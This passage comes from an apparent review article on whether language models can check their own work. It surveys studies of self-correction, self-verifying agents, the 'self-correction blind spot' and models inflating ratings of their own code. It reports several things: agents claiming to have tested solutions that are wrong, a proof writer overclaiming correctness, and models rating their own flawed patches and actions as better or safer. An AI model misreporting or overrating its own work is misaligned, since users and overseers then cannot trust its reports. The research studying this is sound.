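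Retrying the flagged problems fixed 58 wrong answers and spoiled 50 of the 67 that were already right, for a net gain of eight, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. To break even, 85.9% of the flagged answers had to be wrong. Even a perfect detector, with the same number of retries, would have gained only about 66 answers, or five percentage points, because LLaMA-2-7B rarely solved a problem on the second try if it had failed on the first. A stronger model would have different rates, but the same calculation applies to any model and to a fresh reviewer whose findings go back to an agent for repair.

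### Why a check goes wrong

A review fails most simply when the fault isn't visible in what the reviewer looks at. In Hegde's experiment, 67% of the wrong solutions contained no false equation. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, their owner eats three and bakes with four, and the model had to work out what she earns by selling the rest. The model multiplied 16 by 3, then did everything else correctly. Checking each line finds nothing wrong, because the error lies in the choice of calculation. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) examines another failure, the self-correction blind spot, in which a model leaves an error in its own turn that it would fix in a user's.

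Sometimes checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. To judge a plan for solving a word problem, a reviewer more or less has to plan the solution again, and the same model may misread the question in the same way. A long list of names doesn't have this problem, because the reviewer can check each name separately with a small question.

A signal from outside the model avoids both difficulties. Huang and colleagues recommend using one wherever possible, and describe unit tests as nearly ideal when the task clearly states what the code should do. In Stechly and colleagues' colouring experiments, a model solved 2% of the puzzles when it checked its own solutions and 38% of the same puzzles when a program checked them.

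But agents often write their own tests, and the tests can share the misunderstanding. An agent that wrongly believes `weekday()` returns 6 for Saturday might calculate the expected number of business days by counting dates with `weekday() < 6`. The function and the test then both count six business days a week, so the test passes. The result looks like outside evidence because the agent ran the code, but the expected value came from the same mistaken belief as the function.

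Finally, a model may take a request to check as a hint that something is wrong, as people do, often with good reason. Kumar and colleagues told the model in their prompt that its solution might contain an error. Huang and colleagues suspect a similar effect on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options are often plausible enough that a model asked to reconsider may switch to one. Treating the request as a hint can raise *f* without raising *c* much. A new session doesn't prevent this, because the fresh reviewer also gets the instruction to look for bugs. Running the review on work known to be correct would show how often a given instruction produces false alarms.

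### Training models to correct themselves

Training might produce a good self-reviewer where prompting doesn't. The obvious method is to train a model to imitate cases in which it fixed its own wrong answer. Kumar and colleagues tried this for three rounds, and the model's second answers were 14.2 percentage points less accurate than its first. The model had seen only examples that needed a revision. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed the same cut the share of problems where the model changed a right answer to a wrong one from 19.6% to 2.2%, but the share where it corrected a wrong answer also fell, from 5.4% to 2.6%.

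A related method, which paired wrong answers with right ones, failed even more clearly. When the training examples also included right answers left unchanged, the model learned never to turn a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. Both attempts scored 55.0%, so the review did no harm but wasn't worth running.

The errors in the training data also differed from the errors the model went on to make. As training progressed, the model got better at correcting stored answers it had produced before this training (off-policy) but worse at correcting the answers it now produced (on-policy), so the skill did not carry over even between versions of the same model.

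Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns reward. In the first of two stages, the model earns reward for a better second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to what they were. This stops it from succeeding by getting the first answer right and then repeating it. In the second stage, the model earns reward for both answers, plus a bonus for improving between them. The model being trained writes all the first answers itself, so it practises on its current mistakes.

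After this training, the second answer was 4.4 points more accurate than the first. It had been 11.2 points less accurate before, so Kumar and colleagues report an improvement of 15.6 points in self-correction. The share of all problems that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to about 5.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving right answers alone, which is useful but isn't what most people mean when they ask a model to catch its errors.

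Developers have since used reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In a short update to their survey, Kamoi and colleagues mention o1, which OpenAI trained to recognise its mistakes and try different strategies. It is unclear how much self-correction contributed to o1's high scores, but they are a good reason to test newer models before applying the 2023 results to them. A reasoning model has usually checked its work at least once before it answers, so the easy errors may already be gone by the time of a later review.

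### A proof writer that marks its own work

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that a model graded its own proofs too leniently. The researchers trained one model to write mathematical proofs and another, the verifier, to grade them. The verifier learned from scores given by mathematical experts: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. When the researchers asked the proof-writing model to produce a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

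This is consistent with motivated defence. But the verifier read the proof in a separate run and had been trained to grade, and either difference could explain the gap. Lack of grading skill is a less obvious explanation than usual, because DeepSeek started the writer from a copy of the verifier's weights, but training the writer to produce proofs may have weakened its grading. Shao and colleagues don't give figures for how often the writer was too lenient.

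They dealt with the problem by rewarding honest self-assessment. The writer's total reward, for a response in the required format, was

*R* = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the score the writer gave itself, and *m* measures whether the writer's analysis identifies real problems that justify its score. Suppose the proof has a fatal flaw, so *s* = 0. A writer that claims a perfect score gets nothing. One that admits the flaw and describes it accurately gets 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment earns the full 1.00, so the best strategy is to find the flaw and repair it before answering.

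The factor *m* comes from a fix to a problem in the verifier's early training. The verifier earned full marks for predicting the right score, even if it supported a low one with faults that didn't exist. Anyone who acts on such a review will be repairing the wrong thing. Shao and colleagues added a second check, called meta-verification, to judge whether the reported faults were real. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by this check, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

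The trained writer could improve its own proofs. On 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, average scores rose as it got more chances to revise, up to eight attempts in all. The proofs it rated highest also scored above average. However, the scores came from Shao and colleagues' verifier, which the writer had been trained to satisfy, so they would not reveal errors that both the writer and the verifier miss.

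In a more independent test, human experts judged that the model had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. For these results, the model started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each proof 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The same final model wrote and checked the proofs. So a model can learn to check its own kind of work well enough to be useful, although this took dedicated training and, for the hardest problems, a lot of computation.

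### Agents that test their own work

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) examined self-review under more realistic conditions, using agents that do all their work through typed commands. The researchers ran ten agents three times on each of the same 89 tasks. For every run, they found the first point where the agent had a complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that point, and ran the benchmark's official tests on it. This let them compare the test result with what the agent's own first round of checking had shown.

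Agents checked their work without being told to in 99.5% of the runs in which they had a complete solution. The table gives the results for four of the ten and the average for all ten.

| Model | First solution right | Final solution right | Wrong solutions exposed by first check | Exposed errors repaired | Solutions that passed the first check and were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 78.7% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% |
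| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 77.5% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 78.7% | 53.8% | 75.7% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 26.6% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 29.8% |
| Average of ten | 31.9% | 57.3% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 51.5% |

The agents gained an average of 25 points from their work after the first complete solution, whereas Huang and colleagues measured losses. These models are much stronger, and they can run their code, so this isn't intrinsic self-correction. In one case, a proof-checking program rejected an agent's flawed proof and identified the faulty line. The agent corrected that line and the proof passed. Any attachment the agent had to its first version couldn't affect the program's verdict.

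The agents' checks still passed nearly four in ten wrong solutions. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But barely half of the solutions that passed at that stage were right, and about two in three for the best agents. A user therefore could not rely on an agent's claim that it had tested its solution and it worked.

The stronger models' checks exposed a smaller share of errors than the weak Qwen model's did. Perhaps a weak agent makes more errors that crash the program as soon as it runs, while a strong agent's errors are subtler, but Luo and colleagues didn't test this. The stronger models were much better at repairing errors. Across the ten agents, repair rate and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98, partly because a repaired solution counts towards final accuracy.

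Later changes apparently corrected some of the wrong solutions that GPT-5.5's first check had missed. Initially, 50.8% of its solutions were wrong, and its score then rose by 29.4 points, so it must have fixed at least 58% of the wrong ones. Multiplying the share of wrong solutions its first check exposed by the share of those it repaired gives only about 37%.

The labels are also imperfect. Three language models read the records to find the first complete solution and classify the check, and each matched human labels on 77% to 87% of a set of 20 runs. The models were instructed to count an error as exposed if the output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent didn't notice at first. So the unrepaired errors include some that the agent couldn't fix and perhaps some visible ones that it overlooked. A fresh-context reviewer might notice a bad result that the agent missed, but wouldn't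 necessarily know how to repair it. Luo and colleagues didn't send the same solutions to a fresh session, so it is unknown how much fresh-context review would help.

The researchers tried to train better checkers. A smaller Qwen model worked on a task until it had a complete solution, and then a stronger model, GLM-5.2, checked and repaired it. The researchers kept the successful runs and trained the smaller model only on GLM-5.2's part. This raised three models' success rates on the benchmark by 10 to 17 points. Training on GLM-5.2's complete runs, including its own first solutions, raised them by only 1 to 9 points.

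As with SCoRe, it seems to matter whose mistakes the model practises on. The smallest Qwen model reached 33.3% when GLM-5.2 had been repairing the Qwen model's solutions, and 29.2% when GLM-5.2 had been continuing from GLM-5.2's own solutions. Results varied by a point or two between runs, so the gap is only suggestive. Such a gap would make sense, though, because a strong model's solutions rarely contain the errors that a weak model most needs to learn to catch.

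## Experiments that change only who appears to have written the work

A model may approve its own faulty code because it is defending its work, or because it holds the mistaken belief that caused the fault. If the model consistently judges the same buggy date function more mildly in an assistant turn than in a user turn, the mistaken belief can't explain the difference, because the model and the code are the same in both.

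The change of apparent author may not be the reason either, because moving a function into a user turn may also change what the model has to do next. The two main experiments differ in this respect, since one measures whether a model corrects an error without being asked, and the other measures how it rates work it has been asked to evaluate.

### Errors planted in the model's own turn

*Self-Correction Bench*, by the independent researcher Ken Tsui, puts the same wrong answer in either the model's own turn or the user's message and records whether the model arrives at the right one. In the simplest example, the wrong answer is that 1 + 1 is 3. The model ended its turn without a correction when the error was in its own turn, but when the same words were in the user's message, it replied that the answer was 2 and explained why.

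Tsui used three sets of errors. SCLI5, short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5", has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or the wrong way round. Tsui included these because a failure on a question like 1 + 1 is very unlikely to come from ignorance. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school maths problems, where GPT-4.1 wrote a mistake into one step of the solution and carried it through to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder maths problems with wrong solutions that language models produced without being prompted to make mistakes.

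The blind spot is the share of correctable errors that the model leaves alone when they are in its own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own turn) / (share corrected in a user turn)

A model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user turn and 30% of the same errors in its own turn has a blind spot of 1 − 0.30/0.80 = 62.5%. If it corrects none in a user turn, the blind spot is defined as zero, because the model has not shown that it can correct them.

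The average over 14 open models that did not reason at length before answering was 64.5%. Tsui also tested two Claude models because they were among the few closed models for which developers could write the opening of an assistant turn. Each table cell gives the share of errors corrected in a user turn, followed by the share corrected in the model's own turn.

| Model | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC | Average blind spot |
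|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 open models | 91.0%, 49.9% | 88.1%, 18.3% | 62.0%, 20.0% | 64.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82.2%, 69.2% | 88.4%, 32.8% | 38.2%, 8.0% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.7%, 42.7% | 97.4%, 65.5% | 87.7%, 57.6% | 41.4% |

Although Claude Sonnet 4 is the stronger of the two Claude models, it left more of the trivial errors in its own turn uncorrected. The gap also appears outside arithmetic. On puzzles that require tracking objects as people swap them, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 93.1% of errors in a user turn and 12.7% in its own.

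The blind spot is a ratio, so it can make a small gap look large. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 18.1% of the PRM800K-SC errors when they appeared in a user turn and 2.0% when they appeared in its own, so a difference of 16 percentage points produced a blind spot of 89%. Claude Sonnet 4 has a smaller blind spot on the trivial questions, 57%, but it reflects a larger difference of 57 points.

A more serious problem is that nobody in these tests asks the model to check anything. When the error is in the user's message, the model begins a new turn and has to say something about it. When the error is in its own turn, the model is partway through a reply that already looks complete, so it can stop at "The answer is 3." Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate role from position in the conversation, and limits the claim to conversational role rather than authorship. The 64.5% therefore measures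 how seldom these models interrupt themselves, not how they would judge the same answer if a user asked for a review, as in self-review.

### "Wait", and training on corrections

Adding "Wait" after the error, still in the model's own turn, cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. On GSM8K-SC, the average share of errors corrected rose from 18.3% to 79.6%. "But" and "However" raised it to only about 60%. "Wait" gives the model no information about the problem and removes nothing from the context. This suggests that most of these errors could be corrected without a new session.

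But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that objected to everything would not be penalized. Huang and colleagues found that models asked to reconsider their answers often abandoned right ones. Tsui's design can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, which a developer would need to know before adding it to every answer.

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In five common sets of these examples, the median example contained no words like "Wait", "However" or "Hold on", so training on them gives a model almost no examples of an assistant correcting itself. In two sets of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words.

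To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning sets. The model's blind spot fell by 76.0% on average. On GSM8K-SC, it corrected 36.3% of the errors in its own turn, up from 1.9%. It also corrected fewer of the errors in a user turn, 55.6% compared with 65.2% before training, but this drop explains little of the narrower gap between the two. More than 98% of the training examples did not involve maths, so the model had probably learned a general habit of rechecking its text rather than better arithmetic.

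A successful fix doesn't prove what caused the problem, but reasoning models provide separate support. Their blind spot is small and in some cases negative, meaning that they correct slightly more errors when the errors appear in their own turn. Developers can switch Qwen3-14B's reasoning on and off without changing its weights. With reasoning off, it corrected an average of 11.7% of the errors in its own turn. It corrected 84.3% with reasoning on and 86.8% with reasoning off but the word "Wait" added, so it already had the knowledge to correct most of them.

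### The role label inside the model

Tsui also looked for traces of the label inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a model reads text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error, with the error in each kind of turn, and averaged the difference:

*d* = average of (activations in the model's own turn − activations in a user turn)

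This gives a direction *d* in activation space that tracks whose turn the text belongs to. Directions calculated from different datasets were similar, so *d* doesn't seem to depend on what the text is about.

Subtracting a multiple of *d* pushes the activations towards the values they would have if a user had written the text, while the words stay the same. When Tsui did this to Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K-SC, the share of errors it corrected in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 25.8% with three times *d*, and to 31.4% with five times. Subtracting three times a random direction of the same size left the share at 1.9%, and adding three times *d* reduced it to zero. With five times *d* subtracted, the model occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant turn before making its correction, as if the preceding text were a user's message.

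This is good evidence that the role label itself affects correction, at least in two small models. It accounts for only part of the gap, since Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2% of these errors when they really were in a user turn. The word "Wait" hardly moved the activations along *d*, so it must work some other way. Changing the apparent author and prompting a second look may therefore catch different errors, although Tsui didn't combine the two methods.

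### Errors the models really made

Planted errors help isolate the effect of the label because the model can usually correct them. In real use, a reviewer mostly faces errors that the model made on its own, which disproportionately involve things it doesn't know or tends to misread. Tsui showed three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters their own errors of this kind, all previously left uncorrected, in a user turn. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the dataset.

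Llama-3.1-8B corrected 9.9% of its own errors in ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions with known mistakes. Leaving out the two hardest sources of problems raised this only to 12.4%. These models still left around nine in ten of the errors uncorrected when the apparent author was changed.

Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models knew enough to catch. It doesn't cleanly measure the label's effect, because there is nothing to compare it with. The sample contains only errors that the model had missed, so the share corrected in its own turn is zero by construction, and any second attempt might have corrected a few by luck. On the other hand, the user's message in this benchmark contains only the question and the wrong solution, and a reviewer told to look for mistakes might find more. The models are also small and old. Even so, the 64.5% is not the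 share of bugs that a fresh reviewer would correct.

*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (2026) describes a similar contrast in agents that use software tools. On its benchmark of 968 dialogues with planted errors, 12 models reliably identified users' errors but struggled with the assistant's. They also did much worse at dealing with their own earlier mistakes than at criticising somebody else's dialogue. This comparison is looser than Tsui's because users and assistants make different kinds of errors, and the test on a model's own mistakes required a repair as well as a diagnosis.

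### A mathematical explanation that doesn't hold up

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from the mathematics of text generation. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's activations and follow it from one step to the next. If the matrix *J*ₜ describes how step *t* changes a disturbance, the effect of *T* steps is the product

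*F* = *J*₁*J*₂ … *J*_T

The spectral radius of *F*, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue, and it determines whether a disturbance grows or dies away when *F* acts on it repeatedly. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the model comes to treat a growing error as normal. They argue that this does not happen with an error in a user's message, because that error enters the context as fixed text.

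But in Tsui's experiments the planted error is fixed text in both conditions. The model generates neither copy, so this difference can't distinguish the two conditions.

Their explanation of "Wait" has a similar problem. They claim that a word triggers correction if its relative effect on the activations, κ, is greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). For Llama-3-8B they estimate ρ at 1.31, which makes the threshold −0.13. Since κ can't be negative, every word would meet this condition, including ones that do nothing. To show that the formula fits "Wait", they instead use ρ = 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, well below the word's κ of 0.243, but according to their theory a model with that ρ has no blind spot.

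Petrova and Vejsiu's measurements are also inconsistent. They report a baseline blind spot of 64.5% across four models, but their rates for the individual models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 35.7%. The 64.5% is also Tsui's average for a different set of 14 models. For now, the training-data account has much better support.

### Asking a model to rate its own code

Khullar and colleagues avoided the problem of silence by asking for a rating every time. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the main correctness test, models wrote patches (changes to existing code) for problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software issues with tests. They chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve so that wrong patches would be common and plausible.

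The models then rated patches for correctness on a ten-point scale in three formats. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in one response. In the previous-turn format, the patch was in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating. The baseline was a small version of fresh-context review, with the patch in a user turn in a new context.

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than random.

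Suppose two correct patches get ratings of 9 and 7, and two incorrect ones get 6 and 3. Each correct patch is rated above each incorrect one, so the AUROC is 1. Adding a point to all four ratings leaves it at 1, and a developer could cancel out the leniency by raising the pass mark. If only the incorrect patches gain two points, their ratings become 8 and 5. The incorrect patch with an 8 is now rated above the correct one with a 7, so only three of the four pairs are in the right order. The AUROC falls to 0.75, and no pass mark can separate the correct patches from the incorrect ones.

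The results were 0.99 for the baseline, 0.92 for the previous-turn format and 0.89 for the same-turn format. This means that about 1%, 8% and 11% of pairs, respectively, were in the wrong order.

Khullar and colleagues are inconsistent about which model these figures belong to. One passage gives 0.99 as the baseline for a model's own patches. A later passage gives 0.99 for both self-attributing formats when Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches from elsewhere. According to the chart's caption, GPT-5 wrote all the patches, GPT-5 was the on-policy rater, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the off-policy rater. If the caption is right, the 0.89 and 0.92 are for GPT-5 rating its own code, and the off-policy 0.99 is for Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code. Those figures then differ both in which model did the rating and in whether it wrote the code. Only a comparison with the 0.99 baseline would isolate the effect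 of the format, provided that baseline is also GPT-5's.

A baseline of 0.99 is also surprisingly high for a model that reads a patch without running it. It suggests that most of the wrong patches in this set were easy to tell from the right ones, and the loss could be larger or smaller for patches that are harder to tell apart. A commenter on Khullar and colleagues' online summary said that the average correctness ratings hardly differed between the models that wrote the patches, and that GPT-5's patches seemed to get lower ratings than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. The commenter wondered whether the tasks were too easy or the models were poor judges.

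### Where the inflation appears

The ratings rose most for incorrect patches. GPT-5 rated its own incorrect code well above the baseline and its own correct code only slightly above it. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, since a patch already rated 9 can't gain much. Whatever the cause, developers who rely on the ratings are misled most about the incorrect patches that a review is supposed to catch.

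Khullar and colleagues also varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use for reasoning before it gave a rating. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. It did in some cases, perhaps because the text that followed was less like the model's usual output.

The effect shrank or vanished when models rated other models' work. Khullar and colleagues had models rate one another's patches and found that the inflation occurred mostly when a model rated its own patch. On a fixed set of essays that the models hadn't written, seven of the ten models gave harsher verdicts, on average, when an essay was presented as their own. Khullar and colleagues also found that models generally rated their own actions as safer, and an earlier paper on the same bias, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, found the same.

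When Khullar and colleagues removed the cues and put the patch in a neutral user turn, they saw little sign that models favoured their own patches over those of other models. So it took both authorship and the assistant turn to produce much leniency. Reviewing in a new session takes away the assistant turn, and in this experiment that removed most of the bias from the ratings, even though the reviewer had the same weights as the writer.

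It also means developers can easily miss the problem. A team that tests its reviewer on stored patches written mostly by people or other models will see almost no inflation, but the same reviewer may rate its own work too highly once deployed.

### Saying who wrote it

Telling models that they wrote a patch barely made them more lenient, though one might expect it to if apparent authorship causes the leniency. Khullar and colleagues showed models identical patches with security flaws in a user turn, and told them that the patch was their own, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Leaving the patch in an assistant turn shifted the ratings much more.

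A small pilot in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) points the same way. Two models accepted 44.3% of good edits when told the draft was their own and 43.5% when told another model wrote it. With only 11 drafts, the uncertainty was about 9.5 percentage points either way, so the pilot could have missed a moderate effect.

Stated names do affect scores in some other settings. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports score shifts in both directions. It also describes an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised the scores of blog posts and the label "Gemini" lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge. A real model name has a reputation, so such a shift need not reflect self-interest.

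The direction of the effect can also change with the document. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude rated a text about chess 0.77 higher when the label named a rival model, while Gemini rated a different text 0.28 lower under rivals' names. Leaving names out of a review request is a sensible precaution against such unpredictable effects. But Khullar and colleagues' evidence suggests that it won't do much to change how a model judges code that is still in its own turn, and writing "a colleague wrote this" underneath probably won't either.

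### Accepting somebody else's correction

A model might overrate its own work and still accept a good correction. This matters when a fresh reviewer's findings go back to the session that wrote the code.

Guey and Bougault used instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a given word. A model wrote a draft that broke an instruction, and the program confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the error without breaking another instruction. The model then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. For comparison, a model from a different developer judged the same edit in a new conversation. Neither model was told that the edit had passed a check.

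Across 85 drafts by four models, the writers rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the fresh models rejected 20.4%. This 5.1-point difference is the opposite of what defensiveness would produce, but it could be chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections by the writers to 2.7 points more. Guey and Bougault caution that a sample of this size can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

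They also point out another weakness in the comparison. The four writers all rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the edits, but the fresh models rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%, depending on the models. The gap for each writer therefore mostly reflects how strict its comparison models were. Having the same model decide in a new session would have avoided this.

In 38 of the 39 rejections, the writer's stated reason was a flaw in the edit, for example that it spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. In the other, the writer said it preferred the original. This is only mild evidence against defensiveness, because the stated reason for a decision isn't always the real one. The models were also mid-range, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and there is little to dispute in a request for capital letters. An agent might resist more if a reviewer told it that the whole design of its date function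 was wrong.

### Commitment, habit or recognition

Tsui's results look most like a habit learned from training data. The models hadn't made the planted errors themselves, so they had no earlier choice to defend and no text of their own to recognise. The blind spot also nearly disappears when one word is added, or in models that have learned to correct themselves as they reason. A model trained mostly on examples of assistants finishing their answers confidently will tend to do the same, whoever wrote the first half.

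The habit explains Khullar and colleagues' results less well. Their models didn't have to interrupt themselves, because a user had asked for a rating, and more reasoning didn't consistently help. The two experiments probably found different failures, since the model never starts a check in one and checks too generously in the other. "Wait" may help with the first failure but do nothing for the second.

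If models recognise their own text, that would explain why they are generous mostly towards their own patches. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models which have been through assistant training recognise and react to text they generated. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether eight models can tell when someone has inserted words into their turns. Both rely on prompts that mention the possibility of inserted text and ask the model to judge whether there is any. A model that can answer that question may not use the same information when it reviews code. Recognition alone also can't explain the generosity, because models showed little favour towards their own patches in a new context. Perhaps a model treats an assistant turn as its own only if the text also reads like something it would write.

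Khullar and colleagues lean towards commitment as the explanation. They suggest that producing something biases a model's later judgement of it, much as people come to favour options they have chosen. In their closest test of this, a model rated every option in a multiple-choice question, picked one, and then rated them all again. Models tended to raise their rating of the option they had picked. The effect was weaker and less consistent than in the coding tests. It may also be partly reasonable, since a model that has just worked through a question has some grounds to be more confident in its answer.

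One reader of Khullar and colleagues' summary asked how much of the bias comes from the process that led up to the work. That process probably doesn't explain all of it, because the bias still appeared when the researchers removed the reasoning behind a patch. If having the finished patch in an assistant turn is enough to cause the bias, deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session won't make its self-review neutral. Moving the patch out of the assistant turn might, but the baseline changed both the turn and the context, so we can't tell from these ratings whether pasting the patch into a user turn of the original session would work as well as starting a new one.

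Khullar and colleagues describe their datasets and prompts as simple. Some of the models may have inferred that they hadn't written the work in their turn, which would make the measured bias too small. Above all, the study didn't cover agents that work over many turns, or how compacting a long history affects the bias. A coding session that lasts for hours may contain a plan, dozens of edits, several claims that the code now works and several failed tests. The claims could make the agent even more generous towards its code, while the failed tests are evidence against the code that a new session wouldn't have.

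## How earlier answers and long contexts affect later judgement

A model could be a worse reviewer in an old session than in a new one for at least two reasons. The old session contains the model's own earlier answers and usually far more text. The turn-label experiments used short conversations, so they do not show how length affects review.

### Showing a model its first answer

One way to measure the effect of an earlier answer is to remove it from the context. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that did this with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. The researchers asked Gemma which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. A second message reported another model's answer and accuracy, and asked Gemma for a final choice. The other model was fictional, so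 the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. Gemma could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

Gemma's final answer differed from its first answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When an adviser disagreed, these rates were 39.2% with the first answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. When the first answer was visible and there was no advice, the final answer was always the same as the first.

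Confidence is a better measure than whether the answer changes, because a model that can't see its first answer is answering afresh, and its answers vary from run to run. The researchers calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, and compared it with the result of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. With the first answer hidden and no advice, the two matched almost exactly. With the answer visible, Gemma's confidence in it was 21 percentage points too high on average, although the answer gave the model no new information about the city.

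Gemma was still using the question rather than simply copying the answer in front of it. The researchers tested this by asking which of two numbers was even and sometimes swapping Gemma's right answer for the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of the wrong answers and only 8.8% of its own right ones. The effect also doesn't seem to come from text in the context outweighing knowledge in the weights, because it was about as large with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt.

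The last control comes closest to testing for motivated defence. When the researchers said that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size, Gemma switched away from it 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden, so seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. Khullar and colleagues found that naming an author barely changed ratings of code, but that code was in a user turn, where there was little leniency to remove. Telling a session that someone else wrote the work may therefore help more than their result suggests, at least on two-option questions.

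Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model treats its visible answer as a sign of the evidence that produced it. This explanation doesn't require the model to have anything like pride, but it is incomplete, since an answer from a similar model should be about equally good evidence. The larger models Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them. All of these models are now old, and a model either roughly knows a latitude or doesn't, whereas a reviewer of the date function can work through the condition again.

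### How one answer tilts the next

When a model reviews its work, it usually has to answer a different question from the one it answered while writing it. An agent that has said a function skips weekends may later have to decide whether the function is ready to use. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how earlier answers affect answers to different questions in 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters.

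Armstrong put a question such as "Is chess a sport?" in a user turn, inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and then asked a second question about chess. There were 3,600 such pairs, about 120 subjects. The two versions of each conversation differed in exactly one token. The effect of that token is

κ = (log-odds of "Yes" to the second question after a first "Yes") − (the same log-odds after a first "No")

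If the model says yes to the second question with probability 60% after a first "Yes" and 50% after a first "No", κ is ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.5/0.5) ≈ 0.41. A negative κ means that a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely.

The first answer shifted the probability of a second "Yes" in every model, by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of them and 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. But in 15 of the 19 models trained as assistants, κ was positive for fewer than half of the pairs. Some of the negative values reflect consistent answers, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. Consistency can't explain the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, though. Its κ was positive for 12% of pairs when it was told to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, and for 81% when it was given the same questions with an ordinary assistant prompt.

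This complicates the argument for a clean context, which assumes that earlier decisions bias later judgement in their favour. In Armstrong's experiment, earlier answers did affect later ones, but the direction of the effect depended on the question, the model and even the system prompt. The inserted answers were also single words on matters of opinion. Armstrong didn't test the same words in a user turn, so the experiment can't show whether it mattered that the answer was the model's own.

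### Putting more money into a failing division

A stronger form of commitment would be to keep backing a choice after it has gone wrong. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's investment exercise to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. In some runs, the model chose which of two company divisions should get $10 million. In others, it read that a predecessor had made the choice. It then saw how the funded division had performed and split another $20 million between the two.

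After bad results, the model gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million if it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million if it had inherited the choice. After good results, it gave about $14 million either way. So the model treated the failed choice slightly more harshly in the runs closest to self-review than in those closest to fresh-context review. Barkett and colleagues also warned the model that its job depended on sound judgement when it had made the choice itself, which may explain part of this difference.

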